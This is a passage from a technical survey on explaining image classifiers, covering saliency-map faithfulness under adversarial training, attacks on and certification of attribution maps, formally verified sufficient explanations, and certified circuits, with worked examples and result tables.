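4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result means the high-ranked pixels predict the class better than the low-ranked ones. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%. The pixels with the largest gradients were the less informative ones, so a random ranking would have done better. The result was positive for robust networks and grew with the training budget. A small standard network trained on photographs of house numbers also had a positive result, although its robust version scored 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10%.

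The test measures how much information the kept pixels give a new network, which may use them differently from the original. It can also score robust models too highly. If a robust network's gradient traces the outline of a horse, the pattern of kept and deleted pixels forms the horse's silhouette, and the new network could identify the class from that shape.

For this reason the second test, on images where the part that determines the class is known, is more convincing. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so they relied on the digit. The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the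 digit, while the standard networks' gradients also highlighted the square pattern.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Shah and colleagues call this fault feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the top.

A simplified version shows how leakage arises and why robust training removes it. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 in all five places, regardless of which one holds the label. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer has a maximum-margin solution whose gradients are equal in the same way.

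If an attacker changes every number by 0.35, the sum for a positive example can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so the classifier fails. A robust classifier has to ignore small values. Suppose it passes each of the five numbers through a function that is zero between −0.5 and 0.5 and rises with slope 2 on either side, and adds up the results. The score of a positive example is still 1, but the same attack lowers it only to 0.3, because the function is still zero at the four empty places. The gradient is now 2 where the label is and 0 everywhere else. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a network they trained against this attack.

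In this example, the standard classifier's gradient correctly shows what the classifier is sensitive to, since writing a small value into an empty place would change its score. But it would mislead a reader who took it to show what produced this prediction. For the robust classifier, the gradient happens to show both. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would also give the right answer for the standard classifier, because the empty places equal the baseline and so receive zero attribution. This is not guaranteed to work for the images with two blocks, because the square pattern there is not black.

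### Which methods benefit, and how scores mislead

Shah and colleagues tested input gradients. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compares nine attribution methods on twelve ImageNet networks, including five standard networks and robust versions of each. It measures localisation by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and how well a box drawn from the attribution map overlaps the hand-drawn one.

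Robust networks did better only with the three gradient-based methods. They did not differ significantly from standard networks with methods that mask parts of the image and measure how the output changes, or with Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activation maps by their gradients. Across standard and robust networks together, Grad-CAM's box matched the hand-drawn one for 62% of images, compared with 47% for input gradients. Grad-CAM is therefore enough to show roughly which part of an image a standard network relies on, without retraining. However, localisation is a weak test of faithfulness because it assumes that the network uses the object. If a classifier relied on the water in the background instead, a correct map would score badly.

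Two other common measures, Deletion and Insertion, were nearly useless for comparing standard and robust models. Deletion removes pixels in order from highest to lowest score and averages the network's confidence throughout, so a lower value is supposed to mean a better attribution map. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a higher value is supposed to be better. Robust networks scored better on Deletion with every group of methods, while standard networks scored better on Insertion.

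Both results follow from the networks' difference in confidence. The standard ResNet-50 had a mean confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. If two such networks had identical maps and their confidence fell in a straight line to zero, their Deletion scores would be about 0.45 and 0.28. The robust network's map would seem better on Deletion and worse on Insertion. Across networks, mean confidence and mean Deletion score had a correlation of 0.88, so Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either measure on models whose confidence differs.

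### Measuring cleanness, stability and faithfulness together

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) scored the properties separately on the same networks. They compared standard training, ℓ∞ adversarial training, and adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. The smoothing blurs the activations after the network's first block and adds the result to the original activations. The table gives their results for input gradients. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

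| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
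| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have equal attribution scores and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the attribution. The faithfulness score is the drop in accuracy after the highest-ranked pixels are removed and filled in from their neighbours. All three networks had classified every test image correctly, so differences in clean accuracy don't distort this score. However, a network whose accuracy drops sharply whichever pixels are removed would still get a high score. Removing pixels in random order would have controlled for this.

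Adversarial training made attribution maps much sparser on CIFAR-10 but only slightly more faithful. On ImageNette, it lowered accuracy by 25 points and left the faithfulness of input gradients unchanged. Maps from adversarially trained networks changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image, and smoothing made them even more stable.

Adversarial training increased output instability on every dataset in the table, which seems to contradict this, but the increase may reflect steadier outputs. The measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's output, and a robust network's output is meant to change less. If noise changes a standard network's map by 10% and its output by 1, the ratio is 0.1. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 5% and its output by 0.25, the ratio is 0.2, although the map is twice as stable. Smoothing had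 a tiny effect on this measure on CIFAR-10.

The team then showed maps of 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the average rating for "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 for standard networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with smoothing. 58% chose the map from the smoothed network as the most comprehensible. Yet the standard network was the most accurate of the three on both datasets, by about ten percentage points. The students trusted the less accurate classifiers more because their maps looked better, so such ratings reflect how persuasive the maps are as much as how well they explain the model.

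### The map explains the retrained model

Adversarial training produces a different classifier, and the robust network's attribution map describes that classifier. In the networks that Nourelahi and colleagues used, the standard ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the robust one 56.3%, so the two must give different labels to at least 19.9% of the photographs. For those photographs, the robust network's map explains a prediction that the standard network did not make. Even when the two networks give the same label, they may do so for different reasons.

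Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) compared attribution maps from different networks in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*. They used six attribution methods on three datasets to rank the pixels of each image by importance, then measured how well the networks' rankings agreed. Rankings from adversarially trained networks did not correlate strongly with those from standard networks. Rankings from two adversarially trained networks agreed much better, even when the networks had different architectures.

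Some of the disagreement between the robust and standard networks' attribution maps is noise. Two standard networks trained with different optimisers also agreed poorly, and a map that is mostly speckle cannot correlate strongly with any other. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that the robust network uses different features, though it does give good reason to think that its map cannot replace the standard network's.

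Santos and colleagues also drew masks by hand around the objects in 1,200 photographs. With five of the six methods, adversarially trained networks gave object pixels more attribution relative to background pixels than standard networks did. Santos and colleagues note that this appears to conflict with an earlier finding that robust models are more sensitive to backgrounds, which the background tests by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also suggest. Both findings can be true if the background has many more pixels than the object. Suppose 10 object pixels have a gradient of 0.2 each and 1,000 background pixels have a gradient of 0.01 each. The gradient is 20 times as large for an object pixel, but if every pixel moves by 0.5 in the direction that raises the class score, the object adds 1 and the background adds 5. Replacing the background could therefore change the prediction even when the background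 looks dark on an attribution map.

An analyst has two sound ways to explain a standard model that is already in use. The first is to apply a method directly to that model, such as Grad-CAM or boundary-based integrated gradients. The second is to form hypotheses from the robust model's attribution map, then test them by altering the highlighted region and checking whether the standard model's prediction changes. A company willing to deploy the robust model can use its map without this test, but gives up some accuracy.

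### Attacking the map

An attack on an attribution looks for a small change to the input that alters the map and leaves the prediction alone:

maximise ‖map(x + δ) − map(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and label(x + δ) = label(x)

PGD can solve this approximately, but it needs an adjustment. The gradient is constant inside each linear region of a ReLU network, so its derivative is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Attackers usually replace each ReLU with a smooth curve during the search, then check the result on the original network.

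A small change to the input can move all the importance in an attribution map from one feature to another, even when the score barely changes. Suppose the score is max(x₁, x₂) + 1. At (1, 0.99), the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the importance. Raising x₂ by 0.02 gives a score of 2.01 and a gradient of (0, 1), so x₂ gets all of it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero flips in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier constructions of this kind that alter the maps real networks produce under input gradients, the product of gradient and input, and Grad-CAM.

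SmoothGrad is much steadier. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, its map is (0.53, 0.47) before the change and (0.47, 0.53) after it. The drawback is that SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient of a different function, the average of the score over noisy copies of the input.

A successful attack proves that the map is unstable at that input, but not whether the attribution method or the network is at fault. In the example, the gradient correctly describes the score at both points, and the score itself switches from one input to the other. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual tests for largely ignoring how the network's output changes, and propose a stricter definition of which inputs count as similar. A sensible minimum is to report the change in all the class scores alongside the change in the map. If the scores changed a lot, a change in the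 map is justified even if the top label stayed the same.

Stable attributions may not require adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) showed that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce them with negligible extra computation. The benefit often did not extend to attributions based on a transformer's attention weights, but replacing softmax attention with a kernel-based version restored it. This method also has to be applied during training, so it cannot stabilize the attributions of a model that is already trained.

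Another kind of attack changes the model instead of the input. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP query a model on many artificial variations of an input. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model that discriminates on real data but produces innocent-looking explanations under both methods. Testing whether the explanation is stable would not reveal this, since a misleading explanation may be stable too.

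### Certifying which pixels stay important

Even if one attack fails, a stronger one might succeed. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, guarantee robustness for individual pixels by applying randomized smoothing to the attribution map. Their approach works with any attribution method.

1. Choose a percentage K, a noise level σ and a threshold τ of at least one half.
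2. Add Gaussian noise to the image, compute the map, and mark each pixel 1 if it is among the top K% and 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat this for many noisy copies.
4. Certify a pixel as important if it is marked 1 with probability above τ, and as unimportant if it is marked 0 with probability above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(τ) can then change the certified marks, apart from a small, preset chance of sampling error. With τ = 0.75, a pixel that reaches the top K% in 920 of 1,000 noisy copies is certified, while one that does so in 600 is not.

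The radius can be very small in practice. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, it is 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1. In a photograph with 150,528 values, that allows one value to change by 43 intensity levels out of 255, or all of them to change by about a tenth of a level. A higher σ widens the radius, but the network then has to produce its maps from noisier images.

The guarantee covers only the marks in the smoothed map, so an ordinary map of the same photograph can still change completely. It applies to a pixel's rank, not the size of its score. K% of the pixels count as important in every noisy copy, even if the network uses far fewer. Guaranteeing that the predicted label stays the same takes a separate certificate.

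A certified map can still be unfaithful to the network. A method that marked the centre of every photograph would earn a certificate for every pixel. Anani and colleagues therefore report two more scores. The first pastes several photographs into a grid and measures how much of the certified attribution for a class falls on the right photograph. The second deletes the certified pixels and measures how far the network's confidence drops. Among twelve attribution methods tested on five ImageNet networks, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best overall balance. RISE covers random parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The deletion score suits comparisons between methods on one network, but differences in confidence can distort comparisons across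 networks, as they did with Deletion.

A pixel can thus be certified as important without influencing the prediction. Showing that a set of pixels determines the prediction requires a proof about the classifier itself.

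## Proving which inputs or components are sufficient

Unlike a certified saliency map, a sufficient explanation gives a guarantee about the prediction itself. It is a set of input features which, held at their actual values, guarantees the predicted label however the other features vary within the perturbation budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a set S is sufficient for the input x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ that equals x on S and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere

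A set of input features is sufficient if fixing them keeps the model's prediction the same however the other features vary within a given region. This is a robustness property, so an ordinary robustness verifier can check it. Formal methods researchers also call such sets abductive explanations.

### Freeing one feature at a time

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed, which is trivially sufficient, and then tries to shrink the set of fixed features.

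1. Take the next feature on a list.
2. Let it vary within the budget, along with all the features already freed.
3. Run the verifier on that region.
4. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again, as part of the explanation.
5. Repeat to the end of the list.

The linear classifier from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, has a score of 8 at the input (3, 1). With an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5, varying x₁ alone can lower the score to 3.5, and varying x₂ alone can lower it to 2. Varying both can lower it to −2.5, which flips the label. If the algorithm tests x₁ first, it frees x₁, cannot then free x₂, and returns {x₂}. If it tests x₂ first, it returns {x₁}. Each feature is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, but the analyst sees only the one tested last.

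The explanation depends on the budget as well as the order. Below 8/7 (about 1.14), the label holds with both features free, so the explanation is empty. From 1.14 to 2, fixing either feature is enough. At 2, changing x₂ alone can reach the decision boundary, so every explanation from there on includes x₂. The same becomes true of x₁ at 2.67. In general, a feature is necessary exactly when varying it alone can change the label.

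### Minimal and minimum explanations

An explanation is minimal if freeing any one of its features would break the guarantee. It is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. With an exact verifier, the basic algorithm always returns a minimal explanation. Freeing more features only enlarges the region, so a feature that failed the test once would fail it again later.

The algorithm may not return a minimum set. Suppose the classifier has a third feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 0, so the score is still 8. Varying x₁, x₂ and x₃ can lower the score by 4.5, 6 and 3 respectively. If the algorithm frees x₂ first, the score can fall to 2, which is too low to free either of the others. It returns {x₁, x₃}, which is minimal but not minimum. If it frees x₃ and then x₁, the score can only fall to 0.5, so it can free both. It then returns {x₂}, which is minimum.

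For a linear classifier with two classes, freeing features from smallest effect to largest always gives the smallest sufficient set. In a neural network, a feature's effect depends on which others vary, and finding the smallest set can require searching exponentially many minimal sets, meaning sets from which no more features can be freed. Practical methods find just one minimal set and try to free features in an order that keeps it small.

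The order can greatly change the size of an explanation. De Palma and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several orders on a network with 100 ReLUs that recognises ten kinds of traffic sign. For the same 100 images, the explanations averaged 287 pixels with the best order and 852 with the worst. Hundreds of pixels in the larger explanations were there only because of their place in the order, so a pixel's presence in one explanation is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

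### Better orders and batches

The 852-pixel explanations used the pixel order from an early system, *VeriX* (Wu, 2022). It deletes or inverts each pixel, records how much the network's confidence changes, and frees the least influential pixels first. Deleting or inverting a pixel can change it by much more than the budget allows, so this method may rank pixels badly for the small changes that the verifier has to check.

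Its successor, VeriX+, uses the budget ε to rank the pixels (Wu, Li and colleagues, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2024). It lets each pixel vary within ε while the others stay fixed, and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It then frees the pixels with the highest bounds first. This cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356 for a convolutional network trained on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, but made little difference for one trained on MNIST (106 to 101).

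Two other changes save time without altering the explanation. First, VeriX+ tests pixels in batches. It tries to prove that half the listed pixels can vary together, and splits that half in two only if the proof fails. This is quick when long runs of pixels can vary, but when every pixel has to stay fixed, it needs about twice as many checks as testing them one by one. Second, VeriX+ checks the highest-scoring rival class first, because the label holds only if the predicted class beats every rival, so one failure is enough to end the check. With all the changes together, the average time on the convolutional MNIST network fell from 439 seconds to 42.

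Wu and colleagues also adapted an older algorithm, QuickXplain, which tries to free the second half of a batch before it splits the first. QuickXplain shrank the GTSRB explanations from 569 to 506 pixels with the old order, but with the new order it saved less than one pixel on average and took longer.

### Freeing many features with one bound

Testing all the features in parallel and freeing every one that passes is unsound, though faster. In the worked example, x₁ and x₂ each pass alone, but freeing both flips the label. Fixing features in parallel is sound, because if an attack can flip the label by varying one more feature along with those already free, that feature has to stay fixed whatever the program frees later. Running such an attack for each remaining feature in parallel can therefore show that many of them must stay fixed.

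Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free features in batches by using the numbers behind a proof as well as its verdict. For each rival class i, the CROWN verifier produces a linear function that is never below the rival's lead over the predicted class. At the input itself this function has some value bᵢ, which is negative if there is room to spare. Letting feature j vary can raise it by at most cᵢⱼ. The program can safely free a whole set A if

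bᵢ + Σ over j in A of cᵢⱼ ≤ 0, for every rival class i

For the linear classifier with two features, b is −8 and the two costs are 4.5 and 6. The condition holds for either feature alone but not for both together, because their costs add up to 10.5, which is more than 8.

Finding the largest set of features that meets the condition is a knapsack problem, with one capacity for each rival class. It is NP-hard with three or more classes, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It calculates the share of each capacity that each feature would use, and first frees the feature whose largest share is smallest. In an example from the paper, the capacities are 10 and 20, and three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so FAME frees the third feature and then the first. The second stays fixed because freeing it would bring the total for the first rival to 12. In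 tests, the greedy rule came within about nine features of the exact optimum and ran roughly ten times as fast.

CROWN's bounds are loose when every feature varies at once. FAME therefore computes them for a region in which at most m features differ from the input, and frees no more than m. It then recomputes the bounds with those features free, repeats until it can free no more this way, and tests the remaining features individually. The result is minimal only with respect to CROWN's bounds, so an exact verifier might free more. The last column of the table shows the results after VeriX+ used an exact verifier to look for more features to free. Each entry gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time.

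| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

On the convolutional GTSRB network, FAME was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and returned a smaller set, even though only VeriX+ aims for true minimality. This is possible because minimal sets reached in different orders differ in size. On the fully connected GTSRB network FAME's sets were larger, and the exact verifier could remove almost nothing from them, so FAME had settled close to a different and larger minimal set. (A single round of FAME averaged 243 features on that network. Later rounds can only free more, so the two averages probably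 come from different images or settings.)

FAME's speed advantage over VeriX+ is better established than its size advantage. Wu and colleagues had reported averages of 180 and 101 pixels for VeriX+ on the same two MNIST networks with the same budget, fewer than FAME needed. The two teams may have averaged over different images.

### What now scales

Running the verifier on a smaller network also saves time. Bassan and colleagues group neurons that behave alike over the region and replace each group's contribution with the range of values it can take. The reduced network outputs a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. Any set that is sufficient for the reduced network is therefore sufficient for the original.

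The converse fails because ranges lose information. Suppose a score is 1 + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 2, so the score is always 1. If the program replaces each neuron with its range, 0 to 2, the score could be anywhere from −1 to 3 and the proof fails. When a proof fails, the program runs the suspected counterexample through the original network. If the label flips, the feature stays fixed. If not, the program restores some neurons and tries again, starting with 10% of them and adding 10% at a time.

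This gave the same explanations as the basic algorithm in 36% to 56% less time, although the average for a GTSRB network was still 10,235 seconds, or almost three hours. It also gave smaller explanations when stopped early. After 100 seconds on an MNIST network, the explanation averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the basic algorithm.

Bassan and colleagues also checked Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling. At best 25% of their sets were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%. Neither method guarantees sufficiency in the worst case, so failures were likely, but these rates are too low to take "sufficient" literally in the output of a sampling method. Anchors took about a second per image, while SIS was slower on MNIST than the method that proves its sets are sufficient.

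De Palma and Urban's program, FaVeX, speeds up the search further by reusing work from one check in the next. It keeps the case splits from the previous proof, and it starts its search for a counterexample from the last near miss, changing only the newly freed feature. It also stops testing features in batches as soon as a single feature fails. FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as a batch search like that of VeriX+ on networks with 20 ReLUs, and up to 16 times as fast on networks with 100.

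Speed alone was not enough on a network with 230,000 ReLUs. The usual procedure treats a timeout as a failed proof and fixes the pixel. On three MNIST images, it took about four hours each and left an average of 452 pixels fixed, all because of timeouts. FaVeX can instead sort the pixels into three groups: invariant, if the verifier proves the label holds; counterfactual, if it finds a change of label; and unknown, if it runs out of time. Later tests still let unknown pixels vary, which enlarges the region and makes label changes easier to find. On the same images, this took 74 minutes and gave 457 pixels, 207 of them counterfactual. On three CIFAR-10 images, it took 109 minutes and gave 733 pixels, 467 of them counterfactual.

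A feature can be called "counterfactual" even when the explanation doesn't need it. In the three-feature classifier, this happens if the verifier times out on x₂, the first feature it tests. The usual procedure fixes x₂, then lets x₁ and x₃ vary, and returns {x₂}. The new rule lets x₂ keep varying, so varying either of the others as well flips the label. Both are then called counterfactual, and the explanation includes all three features, although x₂ alone was sufficient. The same thing happens to one feature in the paper's nine-feature example. In the tests on large networks, the explanations grew by less than 3%.

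FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, on which the exact method ran out of time or memory. A single round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the complete procedure freed an average of 241 pixels over the full set of images, which leaves about 780 in the explanation. The last step of that procedure can only free more pixels, so its average should not be lower than the result of repeated rounds, and the figure of 476 probably leaves some images out.

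### What the size of an explanation measures

The size of an explanation depends partly on the margin. At the input (1, 1), the linear classifier's score is only 2. With a budget of 1.5, varying either feature can flip the label, so both must stay fixed, whereas at (3, 1) fixing one is enough. Inputs near the boundary should therefore have larger explanations, and so should many misclassified inputs.

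On a fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence together told correct predictions from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, where guessing would score 50%. Size was also better than confidence at detecting images unlike the training data, with an AUC of 0.93 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.98 for traffic signs given to a digit classifier. But confidence needs no extra computation, while an explanation takes tens of seconds even on these networks. Estimating the margin directly with a quick attack might work as well as explanation size, but the study does not compare the two.

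Adversarial training shrinks explanations too. In the same study, the average explanation for a correct prediction fell from 177 pixels to 128. Those averages exclude images on which every pixel can vary without changing the prediction, which made up 4% of the sample for the standard network and 52% for the robust one. Counting those images as having explanations of size zero lowers the averages to about 170 and 61 pixels.

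Wu and colleagues suggest that the robust network needs to use fewer pixels. A simpler possibility is that its explanations are smaller because its score changes more slowly as the inputs vary. If the linear classifier's weights were halved and its bias adjusted to keep the score at 8, varying both features would lower the score by only 5.25. The explanation would then be empty, even though the classifier would still use both features in the same ratio.

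### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen region, and for images that region is usually tiny. The 356-pixel explanations of the convolutional GTSRB network allow each of the other 668 pixels to change by 1% of the intensity range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. If an explanation includes the sign but not the sky, changes this small to the sky won't change the label, but replacing the sky might.

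Early work on formal explanations let the free features take any value, which would answer the question about the sky. Wu and colleagues note that this can make explanations too coarse to be useful. Larger perturbation budgets have a similar effect. When the free pixels could change by up to a quarter of the intensity range, De Palma and Urban's explanations for their largest MNIST network kept well over half of the 784 pixels.

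Explanations made up of several hundred pixels are hard to interpret. De Palma and Urban call one such explanation too coarse to be meaningful, and argue that the counterfactual pixels alone show a recognisable change from one digit to another. This is their impression from examples, and Wu and colleagues also leave the question of whether explanations are useful to people for later work. Some surprising pixels do have a clear meaning. For example, Wu and colleagues' explanation of a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels because whitening them could turn the 2 into another digit. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give those pixels a score of zero.

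The networks are also small. The fully connected ones in the FAME table have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the GTSRB networks distinguish only the ten most common signs. The network with 230,000 ReLUs is far larger, but it was trained for provable robustness, and one image still took more than an hour. None of these studies explains a full-size ImageNet classifier.

For a larger model, an analyst can still use an attack to refute a claim of sufficiency. If an attribution map suggests that a set of pixels is sufficient for the prediction, the analyst can hold those pixels fixed and run PGD on the rest. If PGD changes the label even once, the claim is false, but a failed attack does not prove it true.

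### Certifying a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons or convolutional filters, said to account for a behaviour. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers usually set all the other components to zero or to their average activation, which is called patching, and check on sample inputs that the output stays close to that of the full network.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. A circuit is input-robust if, for every input z in a region around the chosen examples,

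‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

where both outputs are class scores and δ is a tolerance. Verifiers analyse one network at a time, so the team builds a single network out of two. It contains the full network and a copy of the circuit, both fed by the same input, and it outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then bounds the difference between them.

A circuit can match the full network at a sampled input but fail at nearby ones. Let a two-unit network have the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and let the proposed circuit keep the first unit and set the second to zero, with a tolerance of 0.1. At x = 0.8 the second unit is off, so the circuit matches the network exactly. But if x can vary by up to 0.5 in either direction, it can reach 1.3, where the network gives 1.6 and the circuit gives 1.3. Analyzing the paired network finds this gap of 0.3, which exceeds the tolerance. Separate analyses would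 give a range of 0.3 to 1.6 for the network and 0.3 to 1.3 for the circuit, and from those ranges alone the gap could be as large as 1.3.

Setting the other components to zero is questionable because they may never take that value in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness, which tests the circuit on a fixed example x while the components outside it take any activations the full network could give them on some input z in the region. The paired network now has two inputs, and it copies the outside activations from the full network's run on z into the circuit's run on x. In the example with x = 0.8, the second unit could add anything from 0 to 0.3, so the circuit fails this test as well.

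The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal that passes a test. The team ran this search once with a test on sampled inputs and once with a proof of input robustness. The table gives averages over 100 circuits for each dataset. Components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet is a real-world image dataset common in verification research.

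| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All of the certified circuits held across the region because the search keeps a removal only if the verifier has proved it safe. The sampled circuits often failed, even though the certified ones were only one to three components larger. The certified search was slower, however, as the sampled search took only about 0.2 seconds per circuit on CIFAR-10. The results for patching were similar. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero held in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with average activations held in 33% to 63%. Certified circuits of about the same size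 took up to 90 minutes each to find.

### Smallest circuits

If removing any one feature from a sufficient set of input features makes it insufficient, then no smaller subset is sufficient, because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Adding a component to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient, because one component can cancel another. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines its components by exclusive or (XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ). One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and one always outputs 0. The repeated components cancel in pairs, so the whole network outputs x₂.

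The paper calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component changes the output. The circuit made of the x₂ component and both x₁ components is an example, so a search that tests only single removals stops there. But removing both x₁ components together leaves the x₂ component, which gives the right answer by itself. A circuit is subset-minimal if no group of components can be removed, as with one x₁ component and one x₁ XOR x₂ component. A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components possible, here the x₂ component alone. Quasi-minimality is a weaker condition that requires only that at least one component cannot be removed. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with few checks.

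Hadad and colleagues proved that the robustness conditions can restore the missing property. If a circuit has to pass both tests at once, and the patching region includes the input region, adding components never breaks a valid circuit. One pass through the components then yields a subset-minimal circuit. The proof assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs also arises from some single input. This assumption is demanding, and even the network with two units violates it. The first unit outputs 0.3 at x = 0.3 and the second outputs 0.3 at x = 1.3, but no single input produces both outputs.

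When the property does hold, blocking sets can also be used to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components that cannot all be removed without breaking the network's behaviour, so every valid circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest set of components that meets this condition is the smallest circuit. The same reasoning works for input features. In the classifier with three features, the pairs that cannot both be allowed to vary are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. Only x₂ belongs to both, so {x₂} is the minimum explanation.

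Listing every blocking set is impractical, so the experiments covered only those with up to three components. An incomplete list still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the size of the circuit from the one-by-one search equaled this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed.

Even the smallest certified circuit may not be the only one of its size. The certificate covers only the neighbourhoods of the examples in one batch, so it does not show that the network uses the same components for other images of the same class. It shows that the circuit's scores stay close to the network's, but does not show what the circuit computes.

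## Adding adversarial examples to training data

A perturbed input that keeps its original label can serve as an extra training example. The methods described in the previous sections use robust training to make models easier to study, which often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adversarial examples can also be used to raise that accuracy, mostly when training data are scarce, the network is large, or the test data differ from the training data.

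### Why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy

The two-number example from the second section shows how adversarial training can lower accuracy. Standard training can reach 100% accuracy by using x₂, which is always 0.1 times the label. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, adversarial training has to rely on x₁ and reaches 90%. The trade-off is unavoidable at this budget, because (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) have different labels and each can be perturbed into the other. With a budget below 0.1, a classifier that used only x₂ would be both accurate and robust.

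Researchers disagree about which case real data resemble. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) describe both positions in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. Some researchers find an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, particularly when data are plentiful. Others argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if its output changes slowly around each example. The loss of accuracy remains a problem in practice, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) is an attempt to reduce it.

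Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, proposed another reason why adversarial training can lower accuracy, one that changes to training can address. They trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image classifier, only on PGD examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 intensity levels out of 255. It scored 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with 81.7% after standard training. They suspected that clean and perturbed images produce such different activations that a network trained on one kind works poorly on the other.

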